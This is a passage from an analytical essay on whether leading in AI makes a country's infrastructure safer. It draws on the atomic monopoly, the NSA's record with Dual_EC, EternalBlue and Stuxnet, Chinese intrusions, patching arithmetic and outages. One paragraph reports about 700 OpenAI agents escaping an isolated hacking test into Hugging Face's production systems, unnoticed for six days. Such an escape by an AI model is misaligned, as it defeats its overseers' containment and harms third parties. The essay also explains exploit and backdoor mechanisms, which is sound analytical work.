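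The draft has large exceptions. It does not cover technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish their next models before the rules become final. The commerce ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source development, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Foreigners could also still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Exporters already have to register, and an account affiliated with state media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and in early December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal.

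Companies have nonetheless become more careful. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot made their new models less capable of cyberattacks. They also give a reason for caution besides the proposed ban. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

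If Beijing adopts the rules and enforces them strictly, criminals and smaller states will wait longer for strong models, and American utilities will have more time to patch their systems. The rules would not slow China itself, which would keep its best models for its own defenders and attackers. They would also make the American lead harder to measure, because AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI can run these tests in full only on models Chinese companies let them use.

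### The nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States once held a longer lead in a more dangerous technology. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union's test on 29 August 1949.

American officials disagreed about how long their atomic monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, warned in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, said it could take up to twenty, partly because he believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. In July 1948 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, close to the scientists' estimate and years earlier than Groves and the CIA had expected, even though they had the most secret information.

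The Soviet Union caught up through the work of its own able physicists, information the US published, and spying. In August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, an outline of the bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Even with the design, it had to find uranium and build a reactor, which did not start making plutonium in quantity until 1948.

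Chips are AI's nearest equivalent of plutonium, but they are a weaker barrier. A rival needs many chips to train a leading model but far fewer to run one that has been published or stolen. The end of an AI lead may also be harder to notice than the end of the nuclear one, when an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust within days of the Soviet test. As Vaynman and Volpe point out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, nuclear technology has visible plants and few other uses, while civilian and military AI can be almost identical.

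The nuclear monopoly gave the United States less influence than its leaders had hoped. While it lasted, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The United States still had only a dozen or so bombs in 1947, which limited what it could credibly threaten. The monopoly may have deterred an attack on Western Europe, but nobody can show that Stalin would otherwise have launched one. The United States built more bombs during this time and stayed ahead in numbers for years afterwards, but its own cities still became targets.

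Unlike a stockpile of bombs, repairs to infrastructure remain just as useful when a rival catches up, because a patched flaw stays patched. The lasting benefit of a lead depends on how many flaws the leader's operators patch before then.

### Patching against the lead

A simple calculation shows how the speed of patching and the length of the lead work together. Its figures are illustrative and describe no real utility. Suppose that the leader's operators patch half of their remaining flaws every h months, and that the rival gets an equally good model T months after the leader. The share of the original flaws still open on that day is

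2^(−T/h)

| Time to patch half the flaws | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% | 6% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% | 50% |

A browser company may resemble the top row. A water utility with old controllers and many of the open-source projects that Anthropic searched are probably closer to the bottom row. With h at 12 months, operators would need a four-year lead, about as long as the nuclear monopoly lasted, to reach the 6 per cent that the fastest operators reach in four months.

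This first calculation treats the lead as a single event. In practice the leader keeps releasing better models, which find flaws that earlier ones missed, and programmers keep writing new code. Suppose that r new flaws come within reach of the leader's models each month, and that operators take m months on average to patch each one. At any time about r·m of these flaws are open. If the rival's models always find a flaw T months after the leader's do, the rival can use only the flaws that have stayed open for longer than T. The chance that a flaw is still open after t months is e^(−t/m), and adding this up over all flaws older than T gives

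r·m·e^(−T/m)

In this example, ten new flaws appear each month and the leader stays four months ahead of its rival. If operators patch half their open flaws every month, a flaw stays open for about 1.4 months on average. Operators then have about 14 open flaws at any time, and the rival can use fewer than one. If they patch half every year, a flaw stays open for about 17 months on average, and the rival can use 137 of their 173 open flaws. The lead still protects slow operators for as long as it lasts, but it hides only a fifth of their open flaws from the rival.

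For the slow operators, doubling the lead to eight months would reduce the number of flaws open to the rival from 137 to 109. Halving the patching time would reduce it to 55, because faster patching also shrinks the total number of unpatched flaws. A country in this position would gain more from hiring engineers to speed up patching than from extending its AI lead.

The same model roughly estimates the relative advantage. If the rival's operators patch just as slowly, and can start on a flaw only when their own models find it, four months after the leader's do, the leader can use about 213 flaws in the rival's systems, compared with the 137 that the rival can use in the leader's.

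This advantage depends on the rival learning of flaws only through its own search. When both countries use the same software, the rival can often learn of a flaw from the published patch instead, and AI has made this much easier. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn published patches into working attacks, and that its public models, with their safeguards off, could also do so, but less often. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done the same for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The rival can then attack as soon as the patch appears, and its own operators can start installing the patch the same day. If both countries patch at the same speed, each has about 173 flaws open to the other, and the relative advantage is gone. The advantage can survive in private code, because the rival never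 sees the patches.

The calculation also assumes that operators will eventually patch everything. If a fifth of the flaws are in old equipment that will never get an update, operators who patch half of the other open flaws each month will still have 25 per cent of all the flaws open after four months, not 6. The two countries' models may also find different flaws, and a lead would not protect against any that the rival found and the leader missed. The lead can also change, as the fall in AISI's estimate since 2025 shows, and the number of new flaws may rise sharply after a jump like Mythos.

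Finally, the formulas count every operator's head start from the day the leader has the model. A small water company that gets the tools three months later has only one month of a four-month lead left. If it patches half its flaws a year, 94 per cent of them will still be open when the rival catches up.

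## What leadership in cyber operations did for the leader's own networks

The United States has already held a long lead in cyber operations, which bear directly on infrastructure. In the 2000s and early 2010s, few experts doubted that its National Security Agency (NSA) was the best in the world at breaking into foreign computers. The agency had a budget of more than $10 billion a year, and about 90 per cent of the world's internet traffic crossed the United States, according to a leaked NSA estimate. The lead lasted for years, whereas the current lead in AI is a matter of months. If being ahead protects a country's own systems, American networks should have benefited.

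### Nobody but us

In the Second World War each side had its own cipher machines, so the Allies could attack Germany's Enigma without weakening the American machine, SIGABA. Today rival governments use the same operating systems and the same kinds of router. An agency that leaves a flaw in Windows unfixed so that it can spy on a foreign ministry also leaves its own country's hospitals exposed.

Ben Buchanan's *Nobody But Us* (2017) describes how the NSA tried to escape this conflict by closing weaknesses that other countries could use and keeping open those that only the United States could exploit. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a flaw that weakens encryption but takes "four acres" of supercomputers to exploit. He argued that the agency had no legal or ethical duty to repair such a flaw. Researchers have described a real flaw that might qualify, in which many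 encrypted connections relied on the same few large prime numbers. A machine costing several hundred million dollars could crack about one of these primes a year. Cracking one would have opened two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks, the encrypted links that organisations use to connect their sites.

Most software flaws don't pass Hayden's test, because a skilled programmer who finds one can usually exploit it on an ordinary computer. An agency that keeps a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, is betting that nobody else will find it. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but did not say whether it had used them first.

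Buchanan thought the approach had worked well for a while but was quickly ending. Russia, China and others had become skilled enough to find or steal American methods. Messaging apps had begun to encrypt everything by default, so tapping cables yielded less and spies relied more on software flaws. The FBI had also started to use zero-days in criminal cases, where defendants could demand to know how it got its evidence. It dropped some prosecutions to avoid telling them.

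### Dual_EC and the Juniper firewalls

Encryption needs random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, recommended a generator called Dual_EC, which the NSA had designed. It works on an elliptic curve, a set of points with rules for adding them together, so that sP means the point P added to itself s times. Two points, P and Q, are public, and the generator holds a secret number s. If x( ) stands for a point's first coordinate, each step is

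output = x(sQ), leaving out two bytes

next s = x(sP)

In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the points might know a number d for which P = dQ. Anyone who knew d could take one output, recover the point sQ by trying the 65,536 possible values of the missing bytes, and multiply it by d. Since d(sQ) = sP, the result gives the generator's next secret number, and so all its later output. As far as anyone publicly knows, nobody can work out d from P and Q alone, which made Dual_EC close to an ideal "nobody but us" device.

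In October 2008 Juniper Networks, an American company whose customers included AT&T, NATO and the US government, added Dual_EC to its firewall software, using a Q of its own. Juniper later assured customers that a second generator disguised Dual_EC's output. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* found that a programming mistake kept the second generator from ever running. In the same release, Juniper had also lengthened a random number that its firewalls sent openly, from 20 bytes to 32, which gave an eavesdropper more than the roughly 26 bytes needed to carry out the attack.

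In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q. Reading the traffic now required the d that matched the new Q, so anyone who held the old d lost access. By April 2013 somebody had also added a hidden password that gave full control of a firewall. That September *The New York Times*, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had engineered a weakness into an encryption standard, and NIST withdrew its recommendation of the standard. Juniper told customers that its products were safe while it was shipping them the intruder's Q. In December 2015 it announced that it had found both changes, but its first repair only restored its original Q.

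Checkoway and colleagues put their own Q on a Juniper device and decrypted its traffic, which proved that the attack works. They could not establish whether anyone had known the d for Juniper's original Q, who made the 2012 change, or what traffic anyone had read, so the damage is unknown. Buchanan thinks the NSA was probably behind the 2008 design, though Juniper denies adopting it at the agency's direction. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed a Chinese state group for the 2012 change, but public evidence does not settle who was responsible in either case.

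The generator's design made the intruder's work easy, whoever was responsible for the design. The 2012 change replaced only Q and the expected answer for a self-test. Adding a backdoor to sound software would have taken much larger changes, which reviewers would have been more likely to notice.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was NSA code that exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. An attacker with access to one machine could use it to take over others quickly. The NSA reportedly used it for five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. One employee compared using it to "fishing with dynamite", and another said that the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable if the code got into the wrong hands.

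In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA tools. Someone, probably the NSA, then warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May criminals or state hackers launched WannaCry, a self-spreading program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It used EternalBlue to infect hundreds of thousands of computers that still lacked the patch. In England it disrupted at least 81 of 236 National Health Service trusts, according to the UK's National Audit Office, and the health department later estimated the cost at £92 million.

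NotPetya followed on 27 June. Attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. It used EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit, but it also collected passwords from each infected machine and tried them on the next, so one unpatched computer could infect patched ones. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their files. It halted the shipping company Maersk and disrupted the drug maker Merck and a hospital group in Pennsylvania. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

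The American and British governments attribute WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russian military intelligence. US prosecutors have charged individuals over both attacks, but no court has tried them. The identity of the Shadow Brokers is still unknown, though some analysts assume they were Russian.

The NSA is only partly responsible for this damage. Hospitals had two months to install Microsoft's patch, and NotPetya would have spread somewhat through passwords alone. But if the agency had reported the flaw when it found it, owners would have had years to install the patch. Others may also have learned the secret before the leak. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, possibly after capturing them during an American attack.

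### Stuxnet and Iran

Stuxnet is the best-known case of a cyberattack that did physical damage. In 2009 and 2010 it changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. Buchanan counts at least five zero-days in it, an unprecedented number for one operation. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It also spread to around 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran. After a security company found it in June 2010, analysts everywhere could study how to sabotage an industrial controller. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it, though neither government has acknowledged this.

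Over the next three years Iran became a much more active attacker. According to a US indictment, Iranian hackers flooded the websites of 46 American financial companies with traffic between late 2011 and mid-2013, which cost the companies tens of millions of dollars. In August 2012 a program named Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, an attack that American officials blamed on Iran. In 2013 one of the indicted hackers reached the controls of a small dam in Rye, New York. He could not have opened its gate, because staff had disconnected it for maintenance.

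In a 2013 memo that leaked two years later, NSA analysts described the flood of traffic against the banks as retaliation for Western actions against Iran's nuclear programme, and thought Iran had learned from a cyberattack on its own oil industry. The memo is good evidence of retaliation, although "Western actions" may include sanctions. But Iran might have taken up cyber operations even without Stuxnet, since many other countries were building up their capabilities at the same time.

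In April 2026 US agencies warned in an advisory, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), of attacks on the same general class of equipment that Stuxnet had sabotaged. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers were targeting internet-connected controllers and had disrupted several American organisations, in sectors including water and energy. A larger wave followed at the end of July. CISA counted more than 100 water and wastewater systems among the targets, according to Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026), and many of their controllers were attached directly to cellular modems.

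NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that the treatment plant's pump stopped in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people. The city drew on a storage tank, and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump by hand. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, briefly advised residents to boil their water. Officials suspected Iran, but by late August the government had not formally attributed the July attacks.

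A country at war has reason enough to attack its enemy's water systems, so these attacks may have nothing to do with Stuxnet. They still count against the claim that leading makes a country safer. The United States was probably among the first to learn how much damage an attacker can do through an industrial controller, yet 16 years after that became public knowledge, American towns still had controllers exposed to the internet.

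### How often others find the same flaw

Two studies published in 2017 estimated how likely other people are to find a secret software flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private research group, covering 14 years. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of such exploits within a year, and that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. They estimated that at least two people independently find 15 to 20 per cent of such flaws within a year.

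The gap between the two estimates matters over the five years that the NSA kept EternalBlue. If the yearly rates stayed constant, the chance that somebody else would find a given flaw in that time would be about 25 per cent on RAND's figure and between 56 and 67 per cent on the higher one.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers could count. The RAND flaws belonged to specialists who looked for flaws others would miss and kept them secret, and a rediscovery appeared in the data only if the second finder made it public. A foreign spy agency would not have done so, so 5.7 per cent understates the danger. Herr and his co-authors counted duplicate reports sent to software developers. Many people search popular browsers with similar tools, often for a reward, so they are likely to find the same easy flaws. The resulting rate is probably too high for the difficult flaws an intelligence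 agency would choose to keep.

Neither number includes theft. The Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue from the NSA's collection, and the Juniper intruder altered a backdoor that somebody else had left. An agency that considered only rediscovery when estimating its risk would have missed the ways it may actually have lost these secrets.

Both studies also predate AI that can search code at scale. The first country to have such a model may find flaws that no human would, and for a time those flaws may be more likely to stay secret than earlier ones were. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Buchanan, who now advises Anthropic, expects a model like Mythos to find flaws that nobody else knows of. But a rival that gets a similar model can search the same programs in a few weeks. The leader could then lose a large part of its stock of secret flaws at once, instead of the few per cent a year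 it once expected. The size of that loss depends on how much the two models' findings overlap, and earlier examples such as the OpenSSL flaw are too few to estimate a rate.

### Chinese groups in American networks

Much of America's exposure does not come from flaws that the NSA kept for itself. Investigators first identified the Chinese group Volt Typhoon in 2023. According to The Jerusalem Post's *China’s cyber foothold in US infrastructure exposes major vulnerability*, it targeted hundreds of organisations, including some in water, energy, rail, aviation and emergency services. The group uses administrative tools already on a system, so its activity looks like ordinary maintenance. US agencies said in 2024 that it had been inside some networks for at least five years, and the security company Dragos found that it had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small power and water utility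 in Massachusetts.

The intrusions are well documented. US agencies infer their purpose from the targets, many of which hold little worth stealing, and from how quietly the group has kept its access. The agencies conclude that Beijing wants to be able to sabotage infrastructure in a crisis, for instance over Taiwan. Beijing denies any involvement.

Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, appears to be after intelligence. Just Security's *What It Takes to Stop the Next Salt Typhoon* (2025) reports that the group got into nine major telecoms providers and took data from thousands of users, including Donald Trump and JD Vance. It also reached the systems phone companies use to carry out wiretaps for the police. As in the Juniper case, the intruders used access meant for authorised people. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* says that two years later the United States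 still could not say with confidence that the group was gone.

These intruders did not have to match the NSA at finding secret flaws. American and allied agencies reported in August 2025 that Salt Typhoon had succeeded by exploiting publicly known flaws, and that they had not seen it use a zero-day. A better tool for finding flaws would have done little to protect a phone company that had not installed the patches already available to it.

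*The Cyber Gap*, published in September 2026, presents the results of a year-long study group at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Ferren, Segal and Doshi blame the exposure of American networks on insecure products, too little investment in modernisation and unsteady government policy. They find that American offensive operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without meaningfully reducing China's capacity. They want the government to hold vendors liable for insecure products, set mandatory security standards for critical sectors, and use AI to harden software before adversaries can exploit it. They expect China to keep finding ways into American networks even with these measures in place.

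Five years earlier, the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London had predicted that China would be unable to match American cyber capabilities for at least a decade, according to Slashdot's *China's Cyber Power At Least a Decade Behind the US, Study Finds*. The Council's paper describes China's cyber apparatus as a rival to America's in sophistication and scale. China may have caught up faster than expected, or the institute may have overestimated the gap. Either way, the supposed lead did not keep Chinese hackers out of American infrastructure, and Volt Typhoon was already inside some of it when the prediction appeared.

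### What the lead did bring

Defenders of the American approach can reply that the NSA's main job was to collect intelligence and that it did so extremely well. One employee called the intelligence gathered with EternalBlue "unreal". In 2012 the president's daily intelligence briefing contained 1,477 citations of material from PRISM, the programme that collects data from American internet companies. Some of this intelligence presumably helped protect American networks by warning of attacks, although the public cannot check how often. Stuxnet also damaged a nuclear programme without an air strike. And because the public learns of secret capabilities mainly when they leak or fail, the known cases may make the doctrine look worse than its full record would.

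The case for deterrence is harder to judge. China has not switched off an American power grid, possibly because it fears American retaliation, but it may simply have had no reason to do so in peacetime. If it does fear retaliation, that has not stopped it from gaining access to critical infrastructure. Ferren and colleagues find that American efforts at deterrence have not changed China's behaviour. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* reports that CISA's Chris Butera said in October 2026 that actors affiliated with Beijing were still embedding themselves in critical infrastructure, including operational technology.

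No one outside the two governments can say which country's infrastructure is worse off. In May 2026 Trump told reporters he had admitted to Xi Jinping that "we do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*. American agencies and companies publish many of the intrusions they find, while China publishes few. If American hackers are as deep inside Chinese grids as Volt Typhoon is inside American ones, the United States may still have a relative advantage, but that would not make its own utilities any less exposed.

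### From human hackers to AI

The comparison with AI is limited because the NSA's lead was mostly in attack. CSIS's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* concludes that the United States "built a powerful offense" and dangerously neglected defence. An AI model that finds flaws can also help to repair them, as in Project Glasswing. A country that used its lead in AI for repairs might therefore protect its networks better than the United States did when it used most of its cyber advantage for spying.

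Future attacks may also do more damage than past ones. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects, partly because attackers had too few experts to run difficult attacks at scale. He expects AI agents to relieve that shortage. If he is right, the kind of access that Volt Typhoon has kept for years will become more dangerous, and a country that leaves its networks open would lose more than the United States has so far.

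Using a flaw still conflicts with repairing it. In Glasswing, a private company decided to report the flaws its model found, whereas an intelligence agency might have kept some of them secret. Buchanan thinks a state with a model like Mythos would probably want to use it to gather intelligence and to gain access to rivals' networks in advance, which would mean leaving the flaws unrepaired.

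## How reliance on AI creates new ways for infrastructure to fail

A utility starts to depend on AI when a model forecasts its demand or runs its pumps, but not when it simply repairs a software flaw that AI found. Once the utility relies on the model, it can fail in ways the old equipment could not, and the first country to adopt such models is the first to face these failures. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American infrastructure and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

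### Capability and dependence

The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider described the military version of this problem in 2019 and called it the capability/vulnerability paradox. Digital technology makes armed forces more effective, for example by guiding weapons by satellite and letting distant units share what they see. As forces reorganise around these tools, they lose the ability to fight well without them, so an enemy gains more by disabling the tools. Schneider argued that this can make war more likely, because the enemy has a reason to attack the tools first and the dependent state has a reason to use them before it loses them. The danger is greatest when a state depends heavily on technology that is easy to attack.

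Suppose a power line can safely carry 100 units under fixed rules. A model that forecasts wind and temperature lets the operator send 120 on cool days, because a cooler line can carry more current. New factories connect and use the extra 20. If an attack or software fault then disables the forecasts, the operator has to go back to 100 and cut off customers who would never have connected without the model. A rival that still follows the fixed rules doesn't face this risk. The country leading in AI can avoid most of this harm by keeping spare generation near the customers or by signing up factories that agree to disconnect at short notice, but both cost money and reduce the gain from the model.

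Infrastructure operators faced a similar tradeoff before AI, when they connected their equipment to networks. Crichton and colleagues note that these connections let operators monitor and run equipment from a distance, but also gave attackers new ways in. The cellular modems on American water controllers in July 2026 were a later example of this tradeoff.

### Normal accidents

Infrastructure can also fail badly without an attacker. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because of how their parts fit together. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Pumps stopped, and a valve opened to relieve pressure, then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, which meant only that the valve had received the signal to close.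 The operators thought it had closed, misjudged how much water was in the reactor, and cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was small, and nobody had foreseen the combination.

Perrow blamed such accidents on interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, events follow each other so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to step in. People running a complex system need the freedom to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires them to follow a prepared plan immediately. Perrow doubted that any organisation could do both well. He also thought that extra safety devices could make things worse by adding more parts that interact.

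AI control can add to the complexity because engineers cannot tell from a model's code how it will behave in conditions that were not in its training data. It can also link systems that used to be separate. If a water company and a power company buy forecasts from the same vendor, an error in the forecasts reaches both. AI tightens the coupling when it acts faster than people can follow, or when it uses spare capacity.

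AI agents, which take actions on their own, can also interact with each other in ways that nobody planned. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform, during a test of their hacking skills that should have kept them isolated from the internet and from each other. According to andmagazine's *Part 2*, OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended. Behaviour in a hacking test is weak evidence of how an agent would run a water plant, but the incident shows that a leading developer could lose track of its own systems for days.

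Financial markets have more experience of fast automated systems reacting to each other. On 6 May 2010 a large automated order to sell stock-index futures set off rapid selling by other programs, and American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes. US regulators later found that the futures price began to recover after the exchange halted trading for five seconds. The pause worked because it allowed more time between reactions in a tightly coupled system. Most of the programs followed fairly simple rules and were not AI in today's sense.

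Jackson draws on Perrow to argue that governments should expect "normal AI accidents" as a permanent feature of the economy. But Perrow's theory has critics. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled, and found that constant training and open reporting of mistakes kept serious accidents rare. The theory is also hard to test, because it does not predict how often accidents will happen. And AI can loosen coupling, for example when a model forecasts a fall in a grid's frequency and gives the operator time to respond that the old equipment did not.

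### The CrowdStrike outage

A common-mode failure is a single fault that disables many systems at once because they share a component. Suppose each of a city's ten hospitals loses its computers on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all ten will almost never fail together, and ambulances can go elsewhere. If all ten depend on one program that fails on one day in a hundred, they all fail on the same day, and ambulances have nowhere to go. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the expected loss L is higher in the second because the damage is so much worse when all ten fail together.

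The best-known case began on 19 July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike updated its Falcon software, which monitors Windows computers for signs of attack. The company later explained that the update made Falcon look for 21 inputs when it received only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing input from memory it should not have accessed. Because Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

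CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many machines that had crashed could not stay on long enough to receive the fix, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurer Parametrix put the direct loss to the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at about $5.4 billion.

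The faulty file contained detection rules, not one of Falcon's machine learning models, so AI did not cause this outage. But a vendor that runs an AI model in the cloud can also change it for every customer at once, as CrowdStrike did with Falcon. Sending an update in stages limits the damage. If CrowdStrike had tried the file on 1 per cent of the affected machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them. Security companies are reluctant to wait because attackers can use the delay.

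The CrowdStrike outage barely touched China, where few organisations bought the company's software and the government had been urging companies to replace foreign technology. The United States' lead in security software had exposed it to a failure that its main rival largely escaped. China's own suppliers could cause a similar failure there, so the outage is better evidence of the risks of shared components than of which country has the safer infrastructure.

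Data Center World's *Data Center News Digest* describes a later case that involved AI more directly. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration file at Cloudflare disrupted websites and apps, including ChatGPT, for more than three hours. About a fifth of the world's websites use Cloudflare in some way. The company said that a machine learning model used the file to tell human visitors from automated ones. A database change had made the file far too large for the software that read it, which crashed. Cloudflare needed the file only because it used the model, though the crash did not result from a bad decision by the model.

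### The outages of November 2026

The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026) counted at least eight American systems that failed between 12 and 17 November 2026. The table lists seven described in news reports, mainly KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* and Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026).

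| System | Date | What failed | Cause given | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 11 or 12 November | Email and office tools, for nearly a day | Two software bugs, one dating from the summer | None, according to Microsoft |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | Flights nationwide, for more than four hours | A router and a flood of data; root cause unclear | None, according to the transport secretary |
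| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Payments, which arrived late | A software bug | None |
| United Airlines | 16 November | Pilots' applications, for 30 minutes | A technical fault | None |
| Apple | 17 November | App Store and other services | An internal update | None |
| Marriott | 17 November | Sign-ins to its website and app | A technical fault | None |
| National Security Agency | 17 November | A classified internal network | Maintenance and patching | Helped find the flaws behind the patching |

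None of these organisations has said that an AI system caused its failure, and the government has ruled out cyberattacks. The FAA's failure caused the largest disruption, with airlines cancelling more than 12,000 flights. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said that the agency's new AI tool had played no part. But the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reports that he also said, four days after the failure, that officials did not yet know its root cause. His denial is weaker evidence than Microsoft's, which came with an explanation of what had gone wrong.

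AI probably contributed to the outages indirectly, by finding flaws that operators then hurried to repair. The evidence is strongest for the outage at the National Security Agency. In October, AI had helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and US agencies told organisations to patch at once. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had failed to restart after that patching and that this had happened at the agency. A day later he told Congress that the outage was due to "routine upgrades", according to Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures*.

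McLaughlin's *AI models are propelling rapid growth and revealing vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes most of the prominent outages to planned updates that fix flaws, often found with AI. The companies have not confirmed this. Microsoft has not said what its summer network change was for, and JPMorgan Chase has said only that it had a bug.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a count by the security company Qualys cited in The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov of A Security, which sells automated security testing, said that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Suppose that one patch in 10,000 causes a serious outage at a bank. The bank could then expect such an outage about once in 14 years at 60 patches a month, and about once every eight months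 at 1,200 a month. The real increase would be smaller, because suppliers bundle fixes together and no bank uses all of Microsoft's products.

Faster patching leaves a rival fewer flaws to use, but above some speed the patches do more harm than the attacks they prevent. Operators can ease this trade-off by choosing what to patch first. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4 per cent. An operator could install the patches for those flaws at once and test the rest properly, but nobody knows which flaws attackers will use next.

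The week may also have been less unusual than it seemed. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that Rob Karas, an official at CISA, compared that week's network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found that they were up only "a little bit". His count does not measure the damage each outage did, and he acknowledged that the FAA and Microsoft failures were big events. Still, the count weakens the argument that so many failures in a few days must have had a common cause, because outages are frequent in any week.

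### Losing manual skill

When attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and restored the supply within hours by closing the breakers manually. They knew how to operate the equipment by hand, as did the workers who ran a pump that way in Braham, Minnesota, in 2026. Staff may lose this knowledge if they rarely do the work themselves.

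The best direct evidence on AI comes from hospitals. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find precancerous growths. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients beforehand and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a heavier workload or a change in the patients might explain part of the fall. All the doctors were experienced, and trainees who have never worked without AI might do worse.

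Pilots must practise emergencies in simulators for this reason. An infrastructure operator can do the same by running the plant without AI on a quiet day. This takes staff time, and the savings from AI often come from employing fewer people. A country that adopts AI later still has staff who know the old methods, but it will lose that knowledge too if it automates in the same way.

### Manipulated inputs

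An attacker who cannot reach a control system may be able to deceive it by changing what it measures. Power companies estimate the state of a grid from thousands of readings. In a simplified model, z is the list of readings, x describes the electrical state at each point of the grid, and H is a table that relates the two, so that z should roughly equal Hx. Software finds the best-fitting estimate, x̂, and raises an alarm if the leftover error, z − Hx̂, is too large. In 2009 the computer scientists Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that an attacker who knows H and controls enough meters can add Hc to the readings, where c is any error the attacker chooses. The estimate then becomes x̂ + c, and the leftover error is

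(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

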